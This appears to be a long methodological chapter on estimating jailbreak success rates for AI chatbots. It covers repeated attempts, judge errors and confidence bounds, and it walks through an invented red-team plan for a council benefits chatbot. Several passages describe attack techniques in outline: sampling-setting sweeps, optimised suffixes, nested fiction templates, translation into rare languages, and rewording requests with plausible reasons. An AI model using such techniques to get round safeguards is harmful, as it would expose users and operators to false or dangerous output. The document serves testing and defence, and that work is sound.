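Most jailbreak studies report a success rate rather than hours of effort. Suppose the tester of GOV.UK Chat replays 300 known prompts and 12 of them work. The tester then knows that 4% of those prompts worked that day. But the owners want to know how often future attacks will succeed, and the 4% is only an estimate of that. It may be a poor one, depending on where the prompts came from, how many tries each one got and who judged the answers.

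### What the percentage estimates

A success rate is a bit like an opinion poll, in which 1,000 voters stand in for a whole country. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability depends on three choices:

- the population of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent
- the conditions of the attack, such as which settings the attacker can change and how many tries they get
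- the definition of success.

For GOV.UK Chat, one such probability is the chance that somebody who wants false information about benefits gets it by pasting in a jailbreak once. If they can paste it in 50 times, the probability is higher, even though the chatbot is the same. The tester can't observe either probability directly, so the test uses a file of base requests in place of the population and a judge in place of the definition.

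Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions for comparing rates follow from this: the quantities must be comparable and the measurements valid. Published rates often aren't comparable because studies define success differently. Of the seven jailbreak studies Huang and colleagues list, one counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and another had a language model score answers from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policy. Subtracting one rate from the other is meaningless because the first is the share of answers that aren't refusals and the second is the share that break a policy.

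Comparing categories of harm within one study can fail in the same way. If a model fails on 30% of fraud requests and 10% of hate-speech requests, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud requests in the test may have been easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They think the comparison is reasonable if the requests in each category match what users of a deployed system send, as requests from an owner's logs would.

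An attack success rate is a valid measurement only if the product should refuse the base requests and the judge applies the definition of success accurately. Most of the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined did not meet the first condition.

Running the same test twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the developers may have trained on the prompts in between. A comparison can also be fair when the tests differ. Comparing GOV.UK Chat fairly in English and Welsh would need different prompts and possibly a different judge, but the same definition of success.

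### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds, and K the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

For a request with p = 0.01, this grows quickly:

| Attempts (K) | Chance of at least one success |
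|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Generation Exploitation is an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies the model's sampling settings. Its inventors reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But for each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight answers at each of 49 settings and kept the most harmful-looking of the 392, while GCG got only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this comparison can't show which attack is better, and suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it generates during optimisation.

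They also reran the experiment to find out how much the settings themselves mattered, sending each of 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct to the model 49 times at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At high temperatures, many requests that the model had almost always refused now succeeded occasionally, and others that had often succeeded did so less. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-answer average, but the occasional successes raised the second measure because it counts a request if any of its 49 tries succeeds.

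Testers therefore have to apply the formula to each request separately, not to the average. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 1% of single attempts across 100 requests. The first fails 1% of the time on every request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the rest. After 392 attempts at each request, an attacker would have broken about 98 requests on the first chatbot and only one on the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the success probability as unknown and models its spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A tester can roughly estimate the spread by sending a sample of requests 20 or 30 times each and looking at the results for each request.

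Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request from *JailbreakRadar* to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In *JailbreakRadar*, the strongest of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap shows very little, but repeating a plain request may have worked better than most of these published jailbreaks.

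A published rate of this kind is therefore not a suitable baseline for a test that sends each prompt once. If all the requests were equally difficult and the tries independent, an 88% success rate in 50 tries would correspond to only about 4% in one. A product that failed on 10% of single attempts would seem far safer than the system in the study, although under the same assumptions it would be more than twice as easy to break. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the conversion is too crude to rely on. It's better to match the number of tries in the original study, or to report both the single-try rate and the rate after several tries.

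A temperature of 2.0 is extreme, and no ordinary chatbot user can choose it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to normal use in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 plain requests from AdvBench, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models. In their main test, which took one answer per request, the model hadn't failed on any of the 50. With 100 answers per request, it failed on half of the requests, according to a language model that graded the answers. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, though they call this an informal estimate.

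This suggests the effect isn't just a product of extreme settings. However, Llama 2 is an old, small model, and a current product with filters might do much better. An owner can also limit retries, for example by suspending accounts that keep sending requests the filters reject. In that case, the right K is the number of tries the owner would allow.

The number of answers allowed per request can change which attack looks best. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and 32% for DeepInception, a template that hides the request in layers of fiction. When they raised DeepInception from one answer per request to five and cut the rewriting attack from up to 25 answers to five, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The cut also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one,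 so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

Some studies use a much stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if every try works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how reliable an attack is, and the rates it reports fall as the number of tries rises. For an attack that works half the time, five tries give a success rate of 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed. One success is enough to get an embarrassing screenshot, but someone who needs correct answers to a long series of questions needs something closer to success on every try.

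### How judge errors distort a low rate

So far the judge has been perfect. For a real one, three quantities matter:

- α, the true success rate
- TPR, the true positive rate, or the share of real successes that the judge records as successes
- FPR, the false positive rate, or the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly records as successes.

Real successes make up a share α of the attempts, and the judge catches TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge wrongly flags FPR of them. The expected measured rate is therefore:

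TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attack attempts, 1% of them succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The judge records nine of the ten real successes and also flags about 20 of the 990 failures as successes. The measured rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the recorded successes are false.

The same judge's errors would matter little if half of all attacks succeeded. The measured rate would be 46%, and only about 2% of the recorded successes would be false. Judge error matters much more when successes are rare, because the judge then has many more failures to mistake for successes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about estimates of how much content breaks a platform's rules. Known jailbreaks now seldom work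 on the strongest models, so testers who replay them should expect this problem.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), for example, collected 12 million answers from a small Qwen model to variations on 400 harmful requests. The original judge counted 4.4% of the answers as successes, a second judge counted only 0.3%, and just 0.12% were counted by both. On the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, the original judge counted about 1.4% of the answers as successes, or about 420 of the 30,000 answers to each request, and almost all of these were false positives.

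If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 1%, the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. They estimate the error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

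At low success rates, the correction is very sensitive to the FPR. If the judge's real FPR were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 0.4%, and if it were 3%, the implied rate would be negative. To estimate an FPR of 2% to within half a percentage point, the tester would have to label about 3,000 failed attacks by hand. The tester can far more easily read the 29 answers that the judge recorded as successes and discard the false ones. This won't catch the one real success that the judge missed, which the tester can look for by reading a sample of the recorded failures.

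In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, the researchers checked equal numbers of recorded successes and failures from two judges. People agreed with one judge on 94% of the sample and with the other on 98%, and every disagreement was a false success. Since recorded successes made up only half of each sample, about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were false. The researchers found no missed successes, but rightly warn that there may be some outside the sample.

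The more times an attacker tries, the more chances the judge has to mistake a failed attack for a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1%, looking at 50 answers per request, would record a success on 39.5% of requests even if every attack failed. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and they may well cluster on particular requests. Still, judging a single answer is easier than picking the worst of 50, so a tester who checks the judge only on single answers doesn't know how accurate it will be on the harder task.

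This may partly explain why the judges disagreed so much about the 100 answers from Llama 2. The grading model counted 50% of the requests as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a program that looked for refusal phrases counted 100%. Some of the answers without a refusal were incoherent text containing words from the request.

The refusal program did even worse on attacks translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It put their success rate at 96%, the highest of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, while the grading model put it at 2.7%, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A tester who relied on the 96% figure would have made translation the top priority.

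Language models make better judges than a list of refusal phrases, but they can refuse to judge an answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as the judge for this reason. If a tester's software records a judge's refusal as a failed attack, the product will look safer than it is. This will probably happen most with the most harmful answers.

### Errors that differ between systems

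A flawed judge can arguably still be used to compare two products, since both get the same treatment. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) relies partly on this argument. Its judges wrongly flag 37.9% of safe answers and miss 16.4% of hazardous ones. MLCommons therefore warns against treating the rates as precise, and grades each system against a fixed reference so that some of the error cancels out.

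Measured attack success rates can be compared between two systems if the judge has the same true positive rate and false positive rate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

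Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The same researchers tested two other Claude models, Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. A company choosing between the two models by attack success rate would have made the opposite choice depending on which judge it used.

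A team that replaces the model in its product should therefore check the judge again on the new model's answers. Having the same person read fifty answers from each model would probably reveal a large difference, though not a small one.

### What zero successes mean

A replay on a strong product often produces no successes. Suppose all 300 attempts fail and the judge makes no errors. If the attempts are independent draws from one population with a true success rate of α, the chance of this result is (1 − α)^300. That chance falls to 5% when α is about 1%, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate is about 1%.

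Attempts that replay known jailbreaks are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten templates with 30 requests each, and that a template works either on every request or on none. Sending a template 30 times then reveals no more than sending it once, so the tester has only ten observations. If all ten templates fail, solving (1 − α)^10 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the share of templates in the population that work.

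Most replays fall in between, because both the template and the request affect the result. As a rough guide, if results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound is about 4%. This is a good reason to split the 300 attempts across 100 templates with three requests each, instead of ten templates with 30 each.

When some attacks succeed, a tester can allow for clustering by resampling. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted scope, calculates its confidence intervals by drawing whole tasks at random, so that all the runs of a task stay together. A tester replaying known prompts could draw whole templates in the same way. This method is useless when no attack succeeds, because every resample of 300 failures contains only failures, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

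A result of zero is less reassuring when the judge misses successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of the defects. For a judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.2, no recorded successes in 300 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 5% instead of 1%. Without human labels, the TPR is unknown and there is no bound, as *Catching One in Five* points out. The usual correction doesn't help, because it only rescales the number of successes the judge flagged, which here is zero.

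*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the most extensive recent result of zero. The team built jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and tested them on requests about cyberattacks and weapons such as explosives and pathogens. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer also chose 500 combinations, and none of those were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either.

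This is good evidence that those two models resist such attacks much better than the other two, but weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. If the 1,000 failures are treated as independent draws, the upper bound on the share of combinations that work is about 0.3%. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of them would still be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues sensibly report the result as a minimum cost of finding one, and say that passing their test doesn't guarantee a secure model.

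Compared with human labels, their judge also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, while its false positive rate was only 2.3%. If those errors applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests before its expected measured rate reached 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score only 67%. The errors can't be quite that even, because the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older Grok model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, and argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. That is probably true of a difference as large as 63 to zero. But they could measure the miss rate mainly on Grok and Gemini models, because the Claude and GPT models they sampled had produced few successes.

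These bounds apply only to the population of attacks that the tester sampled. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Franco's tree search, which does adapt, got harmful answers from Fable 5 on about 5% of requests. The two results are compatible, since Franco counted success on individual requests, most of them about other kinds of harm. If the GOV.UK Chat tester draws 300 prompts at random from a collection that ends in December 2023, the 1% bound applies to that collection. The tester would have to use judgement to relate it to a jailbreak posted next month, however many more prompts from 2023 they collected.

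The bound also does not apply to an attacker who keeps trying. The tester's 300 failures are compatible with a success rate of 1% per attempt. If that rate applied to every request, someone who tried 392 times would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When one failure is enough

Many red-teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure a rate. Their job is to find out whether a product can fail in a way its owners can't accept, and one failure is enough to show that it can. If a tester gets GOV.UK Chat to invent a benefit entitlement, the developers can start work on the problem whether the tester tried ten prompts or 10,000. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and describe such findings as a kind of "existence proof". They direct their criticism at rates used for comparisons.

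This seems right, so many of the statistical problems with known prompts don't matter to a tester who is looking for failures. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, a single finding may be enough to decide policy. Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in their areas means better safeguards are needed.

An existence proof still needs a definition of success and someone to apply it. At the error rates in the example above, more than two-thirds of the successes a judge records would be false, so a recorded success counts as a finding only after a person has read the answer and checked it against the product's rules.

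Testers need rates again once the developers say they have fixed the problem. Suppose the prompt that produced the invented benefit works only one time in 100. Even if the developers had changed nothing, ten reruns would all give good answers 90% of the time. Getting the chance of a false all-clear below 5% would take about 300 reruns. If the prompt had worked half the time, five would be enough. A tester who finds a failure should therefore send the same prompt another 20 or so times before reporting it, and give the developers the count along with the transcript.

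## Turning the three sources into an attack plan

QA records, research papers and jailbreak collections can easily yield more tests than anyone has time to run, so a large part of the planning is deciding which to leave out.

The example of Benefits Desk, whose details and results are all invented, shows how this might work. An English council has built this chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, council tax reduction and similar payments. It runs on a hosted model, which the council pays an AI company to use through an API. One filter checks each question for jailbreak attempts, the system retrieves passages from the council's guidance, the model drafts an answer, and a second filter checks the draft. Residents can also paste in a letter they don't understand. Two testers have ten working days each before the council launches a new version.

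### The target and the rules

The testers first write down what they are testing: the model's dated snapshot, the version of the system prompt, the settings of both filters, the temperature, and the date the council last updated its guidance. They also note how they reached the system. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, an online guide for companies that build on hosted models, recommends testing through the real user interface as much as possible and reporting which access points the testers used.

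*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing which version of a model to test. Testing a model before it has safeguards shows what it is capable of, but the findings may be obsolete once safeguards are added. Testing the finished product shows what users will experience, but users may find the problems before the testers do. The Benefits Desk testers do most of their work on the new version's web page, and also ask for a private copy with filters they can switch off.

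They then agree the rules with the council. Ahmad and colleagues call it a key challenge to decide, after a red-teaming exercise, which examples existing policies cover and whether they break them. Settling this in advance avoids arguments later. Benefits Desk must not:

- state a false entitlement, amount or deadline
- help anyone make a dishonest claim
- reveal another person's information
- discourage a resident from getting urgent help.

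Ofcom advises evaluators to define each harm clearly and give examples. For the second rule, the model should answer a resident who asks how a new partner moving in would affect her payments, but not one who asks how to hide the partner.

### From old failures and papers to hypotheses

The council's QA file contains 1,200 graded answers from the previous snapshot, including 40 failures. In 15 of the failures, the resident had mentioned a wrong date or amount and the chatbot repeated it. The testers have to turn the complaint "repeats wrong dates" into something they can test.

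Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis that covers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". For Benefits Desk, one hypothesis is that if a resident states a false appeal deadline as fact, the chatbot will confirm it, and the resident will lose the right to appeal. The resident is the person at risk, and the harm doesn't require anyone to be hostile. The QA file has no questions about forged letters, so the testers write a hypothesis for those too.

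Each published finding gets a similar entry, with the model snapshot and the date. Chen and colleagues' popular template had already lost much of its effect on GPT-4 by June 2023, so their result now only justifies including some old templates. Franco's 2026 result is more relevant. Rewriting a request once, often with a plausible reason for asking, still sometimes worked on Claude Fable 5.1, although it was tested without a product's filters. The testers plan to try four reasons that a council resident might give, five times each.

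Findings about languages conflict. In Singapore's red-teaming contest, applications tended to leak data faster in languages nobody had tuned them for. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, even though the later stage of training was only in English. Neither result is much of a guide to how Benefits Desk will behave in Polish or Bengali, so this entry is a question for the testers, who will need someone who can read the replies.

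### Cutting the corpus down

The testers download 1,900 jailbreak templates from three collections. After removing exact and near copies, they have 700, which they sort into 48 families. The templates in each family share a trick and much of their wording. The testers then drop eight families that need an image or more text than the chat box accepts, which leaves 40.

They draw eight of these families at random and add the four with the newest prompts, then take one template from each. Only the eight random families can support an estimate about the rest of the collection. Taking one template per family is a compromise, since two versions of "Do Anything Now" had very different success rates in Liu and colleagues' study. But when nobody knows which tricks will work, trying 12 tricks once each seems better than trying six in two versions each.

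Asking a language model to write hundreds more templates may not add much variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work, though OpenAI's researchers were working to improve this.

The base requests need more changes than the templates. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses far greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. For Benefits Desk, the testers replace all but one of the generic requests about weapons and hacking with nine of their own, labelled R1 to R9. R2 asks the chatbot to confirm a false appeal deadline. R7 asks for a false account of who lives in a household, to get a larger payment. R9 asks about a neighbour's claim. The testers keep one generic request about weapons, R10, to check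 that the model's ordinary safeguards work. The templates are labelled F1 to F12, and the report to the council uses these labels in place of the actual wording.

The testers score each request from 1 to 3 for severity and again for plausibility. Multiplying the scores would rank weapons instructions (3 × 1) level with a rude poem about the council leader (1 × 3), so they list both scores and let the council's benefits manager decide the order. R2 comes first because a false deadline could cost someone months of rent and could easily happen by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it inadvertently than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, and they note that most research overlooks such accidents.

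An attack's plausibility depends partly on how much effort it takes. One of the experts Ofcom interviewed said companies are less likely to act on a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to expose, because ordinary users don't behave that way. This reasoning makes sense for R2 but not for R7, since someone who stands to gain money may be willing to spend an evening on the attack.

### The replay and its controls

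| Part of the replay | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests inside templates | 12 families × 10 requests × 5 samples | 600 |
| Plain harmful requests | 10 requests × 5 samples | 50 |
| Harmless questions inside templates | 12 families × 5 questions | 60 |
| **Total** | | **710** |

Software can send all 710 in an afternoon. The testers then read every recorded success and some of the recorded failures. They split the reading because another of Ofcom's interviewees said red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content.

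Five samples per combination is enough to find attacks that work often, but not ones that rarely work. If a combination works one time in ten, five samples have only a 41% chance of including a success.

The harmless questions, such as when the council offices open, are modelled on the 1 + 1 check in *Do Anything Now*. Benefits Desk refuses even these with nine of the 12 families, F1 to F9. According to the logs, the input filter rejected all 45 of those runs. With the other three families, Benefits Desk answers all 15 harmless questions.

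The harmful requests produce nine successes, all with F10 to F12. The 450 runs with F1 to F9 produce none.

All 450 zeros are relevant and reassuring if the council wants to know whether a resident can break Benefits Desk by pasting in one of these old jailbreaks, but they are almost worthless for learning how the chatbot responds to a request for a false household statement. The filter also turned away questions about opening hours, so it was reacting to the template, and the model probably never saw the request.

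The overall success rate is nine in 600, or 1.5%, but among the families that got past the filter it is nine in 150, or 6%. Even the 6% needs careful reading, because six of the nine successes are on R2, the false deadline, which also succeeded in four of its five plain runs. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't need a jailbreak. The other three are on R7 with F11, which worked in three of five tries, while plain R7 never worked. F11 is therefore the only template that appears to have bypassed a safeguard.

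If F10 to F12 had also failed throughout, a report of 12 failed families would have been misleading, because only three of them would have tested the harmful requests. Three failures are compatible with up to 63% of such families working.

The next step for F1 to F9 is to run them again on the private copy with the input filter off. If the model refuses the harmful requests but answers the harmless questions, the council has a second layer of protection. If it complies with both, an attacker may only need new wording that gets past the filter. Microsoft similarly recommends testing versions with and without safeguards to see how well they work.

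### Time for people who know the service

The testers spend five of their 20 person-days on planning, two on the replay, three on the report and ten on open-ended and adaptive testing. The council lends them two benefits advisers and pays two former claimants for a day each. Microsoft recommends recruiting both people with an adversarial mindset and ordinary users who had no part in building the product.

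Benefits advisers know things that a jailbreak collection doesn't contain. For example, a council might write to a resident asking them to disregard an earlier letter. A filter meant to catch instructions like "ignore the above" could flag that wording as an attack and block a question from somebody who only wants the letter explained. Advisers also know which mistakes cost people money, and how residents write when they are frightened or ashamed. Bullwinkel and colleagues test chatbots by acting as distressed users over several messages, and work with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests.

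NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) reports a finding of this kind from a small test of an assistant for people who care for older adults. NORC, an American research organisation, asked five of its staff from outside the project team to try 28 prompts on safety, suitability for different audiences and reliability. They found that the assistant repeated users' names after the users had disclosed a crisis, so the developers added a filter for personal information. A general list of jailbreaks would probably have missed this, because nobody was trying to break the assistant. But the summary's headline of "zero hallucinations" is based on only 28 prompts, and the summary doesn't give a retest result for the new filter.

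Testers can use the replay results to decide where to start. If the input filter blocked a request, they reword it in ordinary language so that it reaches the model. If the model refused, they approach the same subject gradually over a longer conversation. If the output filter blocked a draft, the model had already complied and only that filter prevented the harm, so these cases deserve the most time.

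### Whether a list narrows the search

A tester who has just read about 12 jailbreak families may keep thinking of role-plays and codes, and never try pasting in a letter with a wrong date. This would be anchoring, in which the first examples people see influence their later ideas. It sounds likely, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by giving only some human red-teamers a list of known jailbreaks. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes even the study of human cyber attackers' biases as a young field.

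*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, which used a language model as the attacker. The researchers reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacking model and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as changing the target model. The researchers conclude that the risks an exercise covers depend largely on how it is designed, and that finding few harms of some type partly reflects the instructions.

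This shows that instructions matter, but not that examples narrow the search. The examples came with the original instructions, so the five sets differed in other ways too. Also, Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were. An attacker that copies a working example would succeed more often and explore less, so their result is compatible with anchoring but doesn't demonstrate it.

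Some human evidence comes from a related task, in which crowdworkers write datasets. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) reports that biases in these datasets start with the instructions the workers receive. By contrast, participants in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a small study of red-teaming software, used a tool's risk categories and attack styles as inspiration, and one wished they had been available earlier, during manual testing.

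Taking the list away may not help much. Google DeepMind's *STAR* (2024) warns that people given a free choice may drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. Paying for originality also has a drawback. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an unfinished draft, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) report two experiments, each with more than 500 recruits who tried to make a small chatbot produce harassment. Those whose bonus also depended on novelty wrote more varied messages but found it harder to get harassing replies, and the replies were not consistently more varied.

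The Benefits Desk testers limit anchoring with a simple schedule. The advisers and former claimants work without the list or the replay results in the morning, and get both after lunch. If most of their morning findings aren't on the list, the council learns that the list was missing a lot, though a comparison with four people can't show how much the list would have influenced them. Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet where red-teamers can get ideas from one another's examples and avoid duplicates. That seems useful in the afternoon, but in the morning it could reintroduce anchoring.

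### The results table

By the end, the table for Benefits Desk includes these entries:

| Source | Hypothesis | Layer that stopped the request | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA file, previous snapshot | The chatbot confirms a false deadline (R2) | None in 4 runs, model in 1 | Failure in 4 of 5 plain runs | Fix before launch, then rerun |
| Jailbreak collections, F1 to F9 | A copied template gets a harmful answer | Input filter | No successes in 450 runs, but harmless questions also refused | Rerun with the filter off, then reword |
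| Jailbreak collections, F11 | The template gets a false household statement (R7) | None in 3 runs, model in 2 | Failure in 3 of 5 runs | Send 20 more times, try new wordings |
| Franco, Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | A plausible reason gets R7 answered | Model in 14 runs, output filter in 6 | No successes in 20 runs | Adaptive testing of the output filter |
| Singapore contest, 2026 | Bengali requests get further than English ones | Unknown | Not tested | Find a Bengali reader |
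| Benefits adviser, morning session | A resident facing eviction is told to wait for a letter | None | Failure in 2 of 5 runs | Fix before launch, add to QA tests |

None of the 20 attempts in the fourth entry succeeded, but recording the layer shows the council that the model wrote a harmful draft in six of them, so the result depends heavily on one filter. The fifth entry lists an untested language so that nobody later assumes it is safe.

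For each entry, the testers keep the full prompt, the answer, the date and an identifier that lets the developers find the exchange in the logs. Ahmad and colleagues also ask testers to record a risk level and their reasoning, which would help anyone who later has to judge whether a similar answer is equally serious.

### Regression sets and private prompts

OpenAI turns some of its red-teamers' prompts into automated tests that it can run on later models. Ahmad and colleagues describe using GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from such examples for OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. A council can do this on a small scale. If the testers confirm five failures and write eight wordings of each, those 40 prompts become the core of the regression set. The set also includes a sample of requests that Benefits Desk already refuses, in case an update weakens those refusals.

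They give the developers 25 of the 40 prompts, five wordings of each failure, and keep the other 15 private. The developers need some examples to understand the problem, but if they see all 40, nobody can check whether the fix works on prompts they haven't seen. Suppose that after the fix Benefits Desk handles 24 of the 25 shared prompts correctly but only eight of the 15 private ones. The developers have probably taught it to recognise particular wordings. If both groups had improved equally, the fix would be more likely to work on new wordings.

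Rewording a prompt that produced a false deadline doesn't test whether the fix also prevents false payment amounts, so the testers hold back a few related requests as well. They need to run the private prompts where the developers can't read them in the logs, and to check whether the company hosting the model keeps prompts for training. After showing the developers a private prompt to explain a failure, they replace it.

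Ofcom recommends a new assessment at every major development, including before and after adding safety measures and once the product is in use. It doesn't define "major", so the council has to. A sensible rule might be to run the regression set after any change to the system prompt, the filters or the guidance, including the new benefit rates each April. A new model snapshot would need the whole replay, with its controls, and some adaptive testing. A new feature, such as letting residents upload photographs of letters, would need another open-ended session, because none of the old prompts involve photographs.

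The council should also expect a fix to cause new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of attack and repair, and warn that safeguards can introduce risks. If Benefits Desk starts refusing every question about deadlines, it will pass all the tests for R2 but become much less useful, so the regression set needs some genuine questions about deadlines too.

### How the published guides compare

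Microsoft, OpenAI and Ofcom would probably all accept the outline of this plan. OpenAI bases its first priorities partly on problems seen in earlier models, and Ofcom suggests choosing which harms to test based on users' complaints about past versions. Microsoft uses a list of known harms in later rounds and expects testers to keep adding to it. All three want the testing to inform later evaluations.

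Microsoft, OpenAI and Ofcom differ on where to begin. Microsoft starts with open-ended testing and draws up its list of harms from the results. At OpenAI, internal staff generally choose the first priorities, and outside experts then refine or broaden them. Ofcom lets the team choose between open-ended and targeted objectives. Microsoft's order seems best for a new product without records. Benefits Desk already has a QA file, so it loses little by having different people do open-ended and targeted testing at the same time.

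The guides were also written for different readers. In OpenAI's, Ahmad and colleagues describe how outside experts test the company's own models, and acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may not manage this at scale. Ofcom's is a 2024 discussion paper, not formal guidance. None of the three explains how to divide time between known and new attacks, what to do when a template fails even with a harmless question, or whether to withhold some prompts from the developers.

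The sources disagree most sharply about numbers. Microsoft warns against using red-teamers' examples to measure how common a harm is, and leaves that to separate, systematic measurement. Ofcom wants evaluators to calculate attack success rates and set their own threshold above which they would call a model unsafe. The choice of which attempts to count can matter as much as the threshold. If the council had set a limit of 5%, Benefits Desk would have passed at 1.5% with all 12 families counted, and failed at 6% with only the three that got past the input filter.
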